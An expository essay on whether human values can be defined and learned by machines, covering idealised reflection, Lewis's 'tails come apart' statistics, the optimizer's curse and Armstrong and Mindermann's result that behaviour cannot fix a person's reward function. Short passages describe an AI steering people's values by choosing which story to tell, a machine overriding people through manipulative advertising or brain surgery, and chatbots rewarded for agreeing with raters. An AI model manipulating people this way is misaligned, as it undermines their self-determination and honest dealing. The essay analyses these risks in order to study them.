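David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that desires create value should want to improve the desires first. We replace a watch's flat battery because the watch might otherwise show the wrong time. If whatever the watch showed were the correct time, a flat battery would not matter. Sobel answered in 2009 that information ensures that a desire is about the option as it really is. Similarly, to find out which ice cream someone likes best, we can have them cleanse their palate between flavours without having any opinion about which flavour they should prefer.

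This is a good reply in Lonnie's case, since he has a false belief about milk, but it does not help in Nadia's, since she has all the facts on both paths. Carlsmith makes the general point with a robot whose code contains the goal of making paperclips. Its programmers could make it cleverer without changing that goal, and could find out what it values without idealising it. Humans have no such line of code, and we cannot require that reflection preserve a person's true values if those values are defined as whatever reflection produces.

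Some other test must then separate reflection from brainwashing. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and a revelation afterwards. Carlsmith considers three ways to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel, and finds problems with each.

The facts alone may not determine the right procedure for reflection, because full information leaves open how much weight a simple principle deserves against a strong intuition, and whether the ideal self should be empathetic or detached. Requiring empathy already favours some values over others.

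A person's present attitudes might determine the right way for them to reflect. These attitudes include meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences or about how they should be interpreted or changed. However, meta-preferences can conflict too, and it is unclear why they should overrule ordinary preferences. This approach also implies that people can't be wrong about how to reflect, yet they do reconsider a method when it would require them to give up something they cherish.

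The remaining possibility, using the procedure the person would choose after ideal reflection, is circular. It is like saying that the best voting system is the one that would win a vote under the best voting system. Requiring that people who go through a procedure approve of it afterward does not help much, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could also be brainwashed into approving of the brainwashing.

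Carlsmith concluded that people partly create their values by choosing which of their possible selves to listen to, and he returned to this theme in essays from 2024. He thought that even if every reflection procedure led to the same self, a person could refuse to follow that self. Stuart Armstrong instead proposed building a utility function from the partial preferences people already have, relying less on distant hypothetical selves. Moral realists, who believe that some values are correct whatever anyone would want, can hope that good reflection leads people to those values.

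### Living with several endpoints

Defenders of idealisation can keep much of the theory without claiming that reflection leads to a single set of values. Carlsmith himself allows that many kinds of reflection might lead to similar values, and he doubts that many of his possible selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. A concept can also be useful even if its boundary is vague. Some people are bald, for example, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs a person must have to count as bald.

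One way to make this precise is to treat V as a set containing one value function for each acceptable endpoint. One option is then better than another if every function in the set ranks it higher. Suppose Nadia has £10,000 to spend on a clinic abroad or a nurse for her father. The impartial Nadia would choose the clinic, and the Nadia who puts her family first would choose the nurse. Both would think burning the money was worse than either. An adviser using the whole set could therefore tell her not to burn it, but not which of the other two to choose. Averaging the two functions would give an answer, but only after someone had decided how to put them on a common scale and how much weight to give each.

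A set of this kind is most useful for ruling things out, and Yudkowsky also wanted his machine to need the least agreement when ruling things out. The set does not provide the single complete ranking that V was supposed to provide, and choosing which endpoints to admit still takes judgement. Few people would accept an endpoint reached through threats or false beliefs, so path-dependence does not make every endpoint equally good. The egoist novel is a harder case, because excluding it requires judging its influence illegitimate, which a convinced egoist would deny.

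Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should align AI with people's aspirations instead of the preferences revealed by their behaviour. Users say they want accurate and honest answers, for instance, but the people who rate a chatbot's answers tend to reward it for agreeing with them. Kazeev and Phan would fix some standards in advance, training systems to solve users' problems competently within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Systems could adapt to different values only if they still met these standards. In a choice between economic growth and conservation, for example, they should present the range of reasonable views.

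The floor would apply regardless of what humanity turned out to want on reflection. If idealised people approved of kind lies, a machine that followed Yudkowsky's proposal would tell such lies, but one built to Kazeev and Phan's design would not. Kazeev and Phan also reject Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' suggestion that the people affected by an AI system should negotiate its standards, because the negotiators might endorse values that violate the floor.

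Kazeev and Phan respond to the objection that these standards are themselves a product of Western culture. They argue that each can be checked against something other than popular opinion, since statements can be compared with the facts and advice can be judged by its results. They concede that the decision to rely on such checks belongs to a particular tradition. A check can show that a comforting statement is false, but not that honesty matters more than comfort. Whether advice is competent also depends on its goal. Advice about education might aim at higher earnings, personal autonomy or social cohesion, and Kazeev and Phan leave that choice to the user. Nadia could get honest, competent and lawful advice about her £10,000 and still have to decide whether her father or the strangers at the clinic should come first.

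## Why the tails of correlated measures come apart (2014)

Even if V exists and a proxy tracks it well across thousands of ordinary cases, the case with the highest proxy score will seldom be the one with the highest V. In *Why the tails come apart*, where "tails" means the extreme ends of a distribution, Gregory Lewis (2014) described this pattern on the discussion site LessWrong and offered a statistical explanation.

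Lewis began with examples from sport. Height helps in basketball, and NBA players average about 6 feet 7 inches, yet many thousands of American men are taller than that and do not play in the NBA. The best tennis players serve fast, but the players with the fastest serves on record were not the best of their time. The highest earners tend to be very clever but not the cleverest people alive.

One possible explanation for the divergence is that too much of something helpful can do harm. Very tall players may lose agility, and a tennis player who practises mostly the serve may neglect other strokes. Lewis guessed that such hidden trade-offs are common. But he found the same divergence almost everywhere he looked (the tallest people are not the heaviest, and the fastest runners are not the best footballers), and thought it would be strange if every case had its own trade-off. His examples were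 casual, and several of his graphs came from an image search, so they do not establish how common the pattern is, and the case for his own explanation rests on the mathematics.

### The ellipse

If we plot two correlated measures against each other, the points usually form a tilted ellipse, which is narrow when the correlation is strong and nearly round when it is weak. The point furthest to the right on a tilted ellipse is not the highest point. One of Lewis's graphs compared the speed of baseball pitches as they left the pitcher's hand with their speed as they crossed the plate. The fastest pitches at the start were not quite the fastest at the end.

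The statistician Francis Galton drew such ellipses in 1886 from the heights of parents and their grown children. Friendly, Monette and Fox (2013), in *Elliptical Insights*, explain how to read a correlation from them. The correlation, r, is 0 for unrelated measures and 1 for perfectly matched ones. When both variables are measured in standard deviations (SD), a unit of spread, an ellipse that extends 1 SD to the right of its centre has its rightmost point r SD above the centre. An ellipse that extends 4 SD to the right has its rightmost point 4r SD above the centre.

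The ellipse is a line of equal density, like a contour on a map, so a few dots fall outside it. In a small sample, the same dot may well score highest on both measures. The stronger the correlation, the larger the sample must be before other dots fill the bulges on either side of the corner.

One reader objected that the ellipse illustrates the observation without explaining it. Lewis attributes the observation to other factors that also affect the outcome.

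### A model with two causes

To show how this works, Lewis imagined that wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness. The two traits count equally, are independent, and each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). A person's wealth is the sum of their two scores, so more intelligence always increases wealth, with no trade-off.

In a population where 10 people are above +4 SD in intelligence, about 430 are above +3. Conscientiousness is independent of intelligence, so roughly 2.3% of each group are also above +2 in conscientiousness, which is about ten of the 430 but probably none of the 10. Someone at +3 in intelligence and +2 in conscientiousness has a total of 5, higher than the total of 4 for someone at +4 in intelligence with average conscientiousness.

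The 10 cleverest people are still richer on average, with a mean total of about 4.2 against 3.3 for the 430. But the larger group has many more chances to include someone who is also exceptionally conscientious. In a population of this size, about 316,000 people, the richest person would have a total of about 6.5, most likely from scores of around 3.3 on each trait. This person has only about a one in six chance of being above +4 in intelligence.

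A reader of *Why the tails come apart* illustrated the effect of group size with two basketball teams. One team has the ten best players among the 1,000 tallest Americans of playing age, and the other has the ten best among the next 100,000 tallest. The first group is about four inches taller on average, but the reader estimated that the teams would be about equally good. If the second group were even larger, the shorter team would win.

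The same model can also make the two traits appear to trade off. Among people whose total is above 5, those with less intelligence must have more conscientiousness to qualify, so the traits are negatively correlated. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. Someone who studied only the very rich might conclude that great intelligence makes people lazy, although the traits are unrelated in the population. Evidence of "too much of a good thing" therefore needs careful checking when it comes only from top performers.

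### How the gap grows

For two normally distributed measures with correlation r, each expressed in SD from its average, the expected value of V for a case with proxy score U is

E(V | U) = rU.

The expected shortfall is U − rU, or (1 − r)U, so it grows in proportion to the proxy score even though the correlation stays the same. With r = 0.8, a case at +1 on the proxy has an expected V of +0.8, a shortfall of 0.2. At +4, the expected V is +3.2 and the shortfall is 0.8.

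Lewis also explained this geometrically, but confused r with R-squared. If we treat each measure as an arrow in a space with one dimension per case, the correlation, r, is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. Joseph Rodgers and Alan Nicewander included this among the thirteen interpretations of the correlation they collected in 1988, and *way number eight of looking at the correlation coefficient* (2019) discusses it. Lewis wrote that the cosine is R-squared, the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, and concluded that with an R-squared of 0.5, a person at +4 SD on one measure should be at only +2 on the other. A reader pointed out that the cosine is r. A drop from +4 to +2 requires an r of 0.5, which is an R-squared of 0.25. With an R-squared of 0.5, r is about 0.71 and the expected value is about +2.8.

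Lewis's model of wealth confirms the correction. Each trait accounts for half the variation in wealth, so R-squared is 0.5. People at +4 in intelligence have an average total of 4 across the two traits. The SD of the total is √2, or about 1.41, so their average wealth is 4/1.41 ≈ 2.8 SD above the mean. The difference is large, because about one person in 44 is above +2 but only about one in 430 is above +2.8.

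### The chance of coming top on both

The formula gives an average, but not the probability that the same case has both the highest U and the highest V. *Bivariate extreme statistics, I* (Sibuya, 1960) showed that for normally distributed measures with any correlation below 1, the two maxima become independent as the sample grows, and this probability goes to zero.

In small samples, the top case on one measure can have a high chance of also being the top case on the other. With two cases, the chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, or two thirds when the correlation r is 0.5, according to Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. Gwern's simulations suggest that a 50% chance requires a correlation of about 0.78 with 10 cases and 0.91 with 100.

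As the number of cases, n, grows, the chance that the same case tops two correlated measures goes to zero, but more slowly than 1/n, the chance of picking the best case at random. Gwern also writes that the first chance approaches the second, but the simulations show it growing relative to luck. With r = 0.25, the top case on one measure was also top on the other 18% of the time among 10 cases and 11% among 20, against 10% and 5% by luck. A formula by Ledford and Tawn, given in *Exceedance-based nonlinear regression of tail dependence* (2018), implies that the chance falls roughly in proportion to n raised to the power −(1 − r)/(1 + r). For r = 0.5 the power is −1/3, so a sample a thousand times larger makes it about ten times less likely that one case tops both measures. For r = 0.9 the power is about −0.05, so the chance falls very slowly.

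Picking the case with the highest proxy score gives better results on average as the sample grows, even though that case becomes less likely to also have the highest true value. The table gives averages for this method when r = 0.8.

| Number of cases | U of the chosen case | V of the chosen case | Highest V in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
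| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 3.24 |

Increasing the number of cases from 10 to 1,000 more than doubles the V of the chosen case, but it also doubles the distance between that case and the best one available, from 0.31 to 0.65.

Real wealth is far more unequal than a bell curve, but this alone does not rescue the richest person's claim to be the cleverest. Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, note that the chance of a double win does not change if we stretch either scale without altering the order of the cases. It depends only on how the two measures are related. (The formula rU, by contrast, does depend on the scales.)

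Some correlated measures do reach their extremes together. Dombry and colleagues give the example of rainfall at several weather stations, which can all have their wettest day during the same large storm. In such cases, the chance of a shared maximum need not fall toward zero as the record grows longer. *Second-order expansions for maxima of dynamic bivariate normal copulas* (2017) calls the independence of extremes the biggest weakness of the normal model in risk management, because it can lead people to underestimate the danger of joint disasters. One of Lewis's readers noted that different sectors of the stock market can seem largely unrelated in ordinary times and then collapse together. Sibuya's result therefore supports Lewis's claim for normally distributed measures, but does not show that the tails diverge for every correlated pair.

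### Regression to the mean and two curses

Statisticians had known the mathematics behind Lewis's essay for over a century. Galton called it "regression toward mediocrity", and statisticians now call it regression to the mean. *Orthogonal and Linear Regressions and Pencils of Confocal Quadrics* (2022) recounts that the two regression lines in his height data had slopes of 2/3 and 1/3. When a couple's average height was 3 inches above the norm, their children averaged only 2 inches above it. Children who were 3 inches above the norm had parents who averaged only 1 inch above it. Because the effect runs in both directions, it cannot be a force that makes each generation more ordinary than the last. The slopes differ because the average height of two parents varies less than the height of one child. The product of the slopes, 2/9, is the square of the correlation, which is therefore about 0.47.

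The winner's curse is a similar effect in auctions and bidding. When several firms estimate the cost of a building contract, the lowest bid usually comes from a firm that has underestimated the cost, so the winner may well lose money. Capen, Clapp and Campbell had analysed this kind of competitive bidding by 1971.

In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), James Smith and Robert Winkler extended the idea to any choice based on uncertain estimates. In their main example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with an SD of 1. None of the estimates is biased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Whoever picks that option and believes the estimate will be disappointed by that amount on average.

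The disappointment shrinks when the options differ more in value, because the best one is then more likely to be chosen. The chance of choosing it is 73% when the true values are 1 SD apart and 92% when they are 2 SD apart. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler reported that the disappointment falls to 0.54 at 1 SD and 0.21 at 2 SD. The original paper had given 0.22 and 0.05, which made the problem look much smaller.

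Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they called "disciplined skepticism", is to adjust each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it. Suppose that the true quality of schools averages 60 points, that test scores add an independent error, and that quality and error each have an SD of 5. A school that scores 70 is then expected to have a quality of 65, because on average half of its lead over the average school is error. An inspector who reports 65 instead of 70 will no longer be disappointed on average. But the adjustment doesn't change the ranking of the schools, so the top school is no more likely to be the best one than before.

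### Why the highest score can still be the best bet

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is expecting too much from a choice, and that the choice isn't bad for that reason. Lewis reached a similar conclusion about charities, which mattered to many of his readers in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. The charity with the highest estimate is probably not the best in the world, but nobody knows which of the others is better. Likewise, someone who knows only two men's heights should bet that a man of 6 feet 11 inches is better at basketball than one of 6 feet 4. Lewis thought the divergence of the tails should mainly make people less confident, and perhaps lead donors to spread their money among several charities sooner.

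The advice to choose the highest score assumes that expected V keeps rising with U, as it does in the formula rU. If people can have too much of a good thing, expected V falls beyond some point, and choosing the highest score becomes a mistake. The top cases on U and V can differ in either situation, so to know which one we are in, we would need to check whether average V still rises with U among the high-scoring cases.

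The advice can also fail when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose a large school scores 70 with an error SD of 2, and a tiny one scores 75 with an error SD of 10. The tiny school's error is larger because a few gifted pupils can transform its average. With the same spread of true quality as before, the expected quality is about 68.6 for the large school and 63 for the tiny one, so the large school is the better choice despite its lower score. Work from 2023 onwards examines errors that are heavy-tailed or depend on V, which can do more serious damage.

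Lewis also assumes that a single V exists, just as every person in the model of wealth has a definite total. Without a single V, the error X, r and the shortfall (1 − r)U have no definite values. The mathematics also treats the two measures symmetrically, so the fact that the richest people are usually not the cleverest, and vice versa, does not show whether wealth or intelligence is the goal. Scott Alexander used this symmetry in 2018 when he extended the idea from measurements to concepts such as happiness and morality.

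## Human values as underdefined, changeable and manipulable (2017–2019)

A proxy's error has a definite size only if the value function V exists. Starting in 2017, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people's values are too unsettled to define a single V. He and Sören Mindermann also proved that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to determine a person's values.

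### Four kinds of messiness

Armstrong (2018), in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, defined four terms that he used often. Values are contradictory when a person has firm opinions that conflict. Someone may enjoy food but want to be thin, or be loyal to their family but believe that everyone matters equally. Values are underdefined when a person has no strong opinion and their answer depends heavily on the wording of the question, as in the surveys about foreign journalists. New technologies create many such cases, because people have to extend old values to them by analogy.

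Values are changeable when they shift with social pressure, a new role in life or new information, including information from fiction. Armstrong suspected that people do not notice most of these shifts in themselves. Values are manipulable when a capable person or AI system can exploit weaknesses in human thinking to push those values in a chosen direction.

Each of these terms describes a different way that values can fail to give a well-defined value function. Contradictory values do not form a consistent ranking. Underdefined values leave several rankings open, especially in unfamiliar situations. Changeable values can produce different rankings at different times.

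Armstrong considers underdefined values the hardest of the four to deal with. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he gave the example of a dubious politician who wins an election and starts to act in authoritarian ways. Citizens could see this as tyranny, which they should resist, or as ordinary democratic politics, which they should endure until the next vote. It has features of both, and people who have never faced exactly this situation do not yet have a preference about it.

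### Steering values through circumstances

In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong describes people with several mild values that could apply to the same question. A person may care a little about press freedom and a little about national security, and mood, wording or the opinions of friends will affect which of these shapes their answer. They may later hold that answer more firmly, and if someone attacks it, it may become part of their identity. In a slightly different world, the same person might have defended the opposite view.

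A sufficiently capable agent could therefore choose people's values by choosing their circumstances. Suppose nobody in a town has thought about whether employers may make lorry drivers wear headsets that detect tiredness. An AI system might persuade most people to favour the headsets by starting with the story of a fatal crash, or turn most people against them by starting with a driver who lost his job. Both stories could be true. If the system's task is to give people what they want, and headsets are easy to supply, it has a reason to start with the crash.

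Designers cannot solve this problem by ignoring every value that depends on circumstances, because unless circumstances fill the gaps, people's values remain underdefined and the system has nothing definite to maximise. This led Armstrong to look for ways a machine could learn people's values without influencing them. Other researchers have modelled that problem formally since 2024.

There may be several safe ways to fill the gaps, so somebody has to choose one. Armstrong concluded that making human values precise is itself a value-laden choice. He illustrated this by asking whether the way we behave when drunk reveals our true values. He answered by asking whether we want it to, and we will probably be sober when we decide how much a drunk person's wishes should count.

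One of his readers mentioned a legend that the ancient Sumerians reconsidered every major sober decision while drunk and every major drunken decision while sober, and acted only if both selves agreed. This rule favours leaving things as they are, because either self can veto a change.

### Is it only learning?

A reader of *Defining the ways human values are messy* objected that much of what it calls messy is not messy at all, because people's preferences depend on context and people learn. The reader gave the example of someone who cares more about food than about weight, becomes fat, has health problems and then cares more about weight. A perfect Bayesian, who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, would do the same. On this view, people are open to suggestion mainly because they cannot foresee consequences, and they would have much firmer preferences if they could live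 with each option for a while.

This explains the example well if the person cared about health all along and had underestimated the risk. In that case, only a belief has changed, and a single value function could fit the person's choices before and after. But Armstrong replied that people also change their values in response to experience or social pressure. Someone who starts to care about being thin because their friends do may not have learned anything about the consequences.

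A perfect Bayesian reaches the same beliefs from the same evidence, whatever order it arrives in. But Nadia, the imaginary woman who read an argument for impartiality and nursed her father, ended up with different values depending on which came first. If real people are like her, Bayesian learning cannot fully explain how their values change. Trying out each option is also a problem, because living with a choice, such as whether to have children, may change the person judging it.

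### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) is about what an observer could learn about the values of someone who makes mistakes. In the paper's model, a person has two parts. The reward function, R, assigns each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes the person's skill, errors and biases. The result, p(R), is the person's policy, π, which specifies what they would do in every possible situation.

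An observer sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer knows π perfectly, so that a shortage of data could not be the problem. The task is then to split π into the right p and R.

Suppose Omar takes cake whenever someone offers him a choice of cake or fruit. The table gives three explanations.

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward |
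| Anti-rational cake-hater | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Picks cake whatever the rewards are |

All three predict exactly what Omar does, but they imply different actions for a helper. If Omar loves cake, the helper should buy him some. If he hates it and cannot stop choosing it, the helper should hide it. If he wants nothing, the helper's actions make no difference.

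The same three explanations fit any behaviour, however complicated. In the first, the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the highest immediate reward, so every slip and bias counts as something the person wanted. The second reverses the sign of the rewards and has the planner pick the lowest, so everything the person does is a mistake. The third has a planner that ignores the rewards and a reward function that is zero everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs of planner and reward function degenerate.

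We can also use the creature of habit to prove that every reward function fits the observed behaviour. For any reward function R, let p be a planner that produces the observed policy π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it means that observing behaviour cannot rule out any reward function unless we assume something about the planner.

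Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. Rewards, like utilities, have an arbitrary unit and zero point, which is harmless. Behaviour in one environment may also fit several rewards. Observing someone in enough different environments removes this second ambiguity if they always act optimally, but observing more environments does not necessarily help if they are irrational.

### How badly a helper could do

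If the observer is a machine that wants to help, it might look for a policy that does tolerably well under every possible R. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that there is a limit to how safe such a policy can be. Regret is the difference between the best total reward the machine could have achieved and the total it actually achieves. For any policy π that the machine follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

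For at least one reward function, the machine's policy has at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

This is because every reward function R has an opposite, −R. A policy's regret under R is the distance between its score and the best possible score. Under −R the order is reversed, so the policy's regret is the distance between its score under R and the worst possible score under R. These two distances add up to the whole range from best to worst, so at least one must be half the range or more.

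A helper who wrongly guesses whether Omar loves or hates cake loses 1. A helper who tosses a coin loses ½ on average under either explanation, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller average loss.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner–reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a full description of the pair.

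Suppose the shortest program for Omar's complete behaviour is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit his behaviour must together be nearly that long, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour. But each degenerate pair needs only the million-bit program and a few extra instructions, such as "ignore the rewards" or "give 1 to whatever this program does". The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest possible. This assumes a reasonable programming language, in which basic operations are short. In a language designed to represent the sensible pair by a single symbol, that pair would be the simplest.

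Excluding the three degenerate pairs would not solve the problem. Define the planner −p as the one that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

For any sensible explanation of Omar's behaviour, another with exactly opposite values fits equally well and differs only by two changes of sign, so simplicity is not a reliable way to choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered penalising slow programs as well as long ones, but this does not rule out the creature-of-habit explanation, which runs about as fast as the behaviour itself.

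They also argued that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which influences on a person are biases and how strong each one is. For example, it must include how much a random number changes the price someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, which suggests that behaviour does not determine them. Philosophers and economists have also searched for a simple method for centuries without success.

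This part of the argument is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. A more informative description can be shorter. For example, "the first million digits of pi" is much shorter than the digits themselves, and it also identifies their source. If the brain produces behaviour by applying something like a planner to something like a reward function, the sensible pair might be the shortest description of that behaviour. The result about opposite values would hold even then.

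### Normative assumptions

People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as rational. These assumptions distinguish between pairs that predict the same behaviour. For example, assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want rules out the cake-hater.

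In his 2017 essay *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong looks for other such assumptions. One is that people's expressions of regret are accurate. If Omar says "I shouldn't have eaten that", we infer that he wanted something other than what he chose. But people also lie and deceive themselves, so we need to know which statements to trust. Asking other people to label the lies doesn't solve this problem, because their labels could be biased too.

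Another assumption concerns which differences between situations matter. Nobody thinks it irrational to want cereal in the morning and curry at lunch. Armstrong compares three reasons why a customer might pay more for the same product:

- The customer has just seen a large random number.
- The seller has paid the customer a compliment.
- The seller has paid the customer a compliment, and the whole exchange will be broadcast to the world.

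He would call the first a bias, the second something in between, and the last perfectly rational. The change in behaviour could be the same in all three cases, so our verdicts must come from a prior view of what people care about. A reader of the essay applied this to money pumps. A stamp collector who pays for a cycle of swaps is irrational if she wants only the stamps, but not if she enjoys swapping them.

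*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) develops the same framework. It assumes that anyone who knows both a person's planner and their behaviour can deduce their reward function. This holds for planners that produce different behaviour for different rewards, but not for the creature of habit, whose planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

A reader of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* expected a modest set of constraints to come close enough to identifying a person's values. He described going into the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. This seems to rule out any theory on which he wanted to be stabbed, and Armstrong agreed that any particular silly reward function is easy to exclude. But a vast number remain, many of them simpler than the sensible one, and Armstrong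 thought that anyone who added enough examples to exclude them all would in effect have written the sensible reward function by hand. Neither had a worked-out set of constraints to test, so the exchange left open how many are needed.

Even a machine with the right reward function R might not leave people in control. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a machine that can override a person's behaviour, for instance by manipulative advertising or, at the extreme, by brain surgery. If the person makes mistakes, the machine can score higher on R by making them pursue it with perfect rationality. They note that their framework does not yet include mental integrity or self-determination. A person might well value these, but the machine would protect them only if R included them.

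### Building an adequate utility function

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for turning the values of one person, at or around one moment, into a utility function. Its basic unit is the partial preference, which compares two imagined situations that differ in only one respect, such as being rich instead of poor. Armstrong looks for these preferences in people's mental models instead of their behaviour, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. He acknowledges that treating them as the basis of a person's values is itself a normative assumption.

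The process has four main steps:

1. Collect partial preferences, for example by asking brief hypothetical questions. A long conversation might create new preferences instead of revealing existing ones.
2. Give each preference a weight according to its strength, and extend it to situations the person has not considered. Preferences about very unfamiliar situations count for less.
3. Put the preferences on a common scale and add them up.
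4. Adjust the weights according to the person's meta-preferences.

Suppose Omar's enjoyment of cake has a weight of 3 and his wish to be healthy, which favours fruit, has a weight of 2. Cake then ranks higher. But Omar also wishes he were less ruled by his cravings. If this meta-preference halves the weight of his enjoyment, cake falls to 1.5 and fruit ranks higher. If it reduces the weight by only a quarter, cake falls to 2.25 and still ranks higher. The result depends on a decision about how much influence a meta-preference should have.

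On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Armstrong explained why he wanted a utility function even though human preferences hardly resemble one. He argued that people who learn to modify their own minds will probably make their preferences more consistent, because inconsistency puts them at a disadvantage. He would rather deliberately construct something stable than let values drift until they settle.

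Armstrong did not want to reach stability through Rawls's reflective equilibrium. The easiest way to reach such an equilibrium is to have very simple preferences, or none. Defenders of idealised values usually hope for convergence, but if people with very different values all ended up at the same point, Armstrong would suspect that the process had thrown away much of what they cared about.

For these reasons he aimed for a function that would be "adequate" rather than elegant or uniquely correct. Many versions could be acceptable as long as they kept most of what a person cares about and avoided disaster. For example, even a rough synthesis should rule out preventing pain by ending all human contact, because that would violate so many people's preferences.

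The agenda leaves hard problems unsolved. To find a partial preference in someone's brain, researchers would need to know which brain activity represents "rich" or "I". Extending preferences to new situations can be just as hard, since a person may value happy experiences without knowing how to tell whether an unfamiliar kind of machine has them. People may also reject a function described as their true preferences simply because a machine presented it. And a cruel person's function would be cruel, since the process is meant to represent people's values rather than improve them.

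### Does the theorem show that V does not exist?

Armstrong began *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* by claiming that humans have no values unless we make strong assumptions about their rationality. His theorem shows only that a person's behaviour is compatible with every reward function R, and one of these could still be the true one.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which evidence beyond behaviour would help show what someone wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob has been betting with great confidence, and she stays in the game. Perhaps she wants to win money and has calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, wants him to win, and has judged from his confidence that he will. Both explanations fit her choice. If we could read Alice's mind like a computer program, we might see whether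 she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but we would still have to know what each part of the program represented.

Knowing an agent's complete program is not always enough to determine what it wants. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong imagines a simple agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses a second button until the outsider flips the switch again. Even though we know everything about how it works, we can say that it wants to press the first button and the switch impairs it, that it wants to press the second and the switch frees it, or that the switch changes what it wants. Unlike Alice's program, this agent's has no separate steps for estimating and choosing. How much brain research can reveal about V depends partly on whether human brains have separate parts for these two tasks.

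Neuroscientists have found some evidence that the brain represents the rewards of outcomes and the expected value of actions. But in 2024, Aronowitz's *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* argued that neither fully captures a person's values. In a discussion with Armstrong, the researcher Steven Byrnes similarly suggested that even with a perfect model of the brain, we would still need a rule for inferring preferences and biases from it.

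Evolution provides some evidence too. Since natural selection shaped humans, we can expect most people to want food, safety and company, and we can explain why Omar finds sugar attractive. But we cannot infer from this whether his taste for cake is one of his values or a weakness he would be better off without. Armstrong and Mindermann reject the assumption that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. People who use contraception, for example, are not mistaken about what they want merely because they leave fewer descendants.

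One of Armstrong's readers raised another possibility, that a person might not be made up of a planner and a reward function at all. If so, no way of splitting their behaviour into the two is the true one, though some are more useful than others. Armstrong's later essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* comes close to this view. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that we treat others as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict them. Armstrong proposed that we attribute preferences to people to find out what would satisfy them. Charlie Steiner later asked what Goodhart's law could mean if this is all that preferences are.

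### What later results add

Later researchers have mostly studied which assumptions make it possible to infer someone's rewards. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review work on this problem in economics and computer science. They give a formula that always fits perfectly by setting the reward for an action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If a driver takes the bridge on 90% of days and the tunnel on 10%, the rewards are about −0.11 and −2.30. These rewards reproduce her choices exactly under the standard model, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. But they represent her habits as goals, like the first degenerate pair, and so predict that she will still head for the bridge on 90% of days after it has closed.

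Inference can work well with stronger assumptions. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred route preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Another study examined professional tennis players' serves. Hardly anyone disputes that players want to win, so the researchers could assume this goal and infer what the players believed about their own serves. They concluded that some of these beliefs were distorted.

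Weaker assumptions about how people choose let an observer infer less about their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning, and assumes only that their average loss compared with the best choice shrinks to zero. In general, an observer can then infer only the favourite action in each situation. We could learn that Omar prefers cake to everything else on the table, but not whether he prefers fruit to bread. An observer can infer more about people who follow the standard model, because they choose a slightly worse option more often than a much worse one. But the standard model requires people to estimate values perfectly, which real people do not do.

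Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds in which a person's recorded history is identical but the best action differs. Any method using only this history must give the same answers with the same probabilities in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. The paper adds that reliable statements from the person, experiments or justified assumptions could distinguish the worlds.

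The mathematical model in *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) includes users with confirmation bias, who discount bad results and hold on to what they expected. Such a user may keep choosing a worse option forever, which looks just like preferring it. An experiment can reveal this bias through a series of interventions that give the user no reward. But the paper also describes a fixed kind of bias for which actions alone still can't distinguish a biased user from an unbiased user in a different environment.

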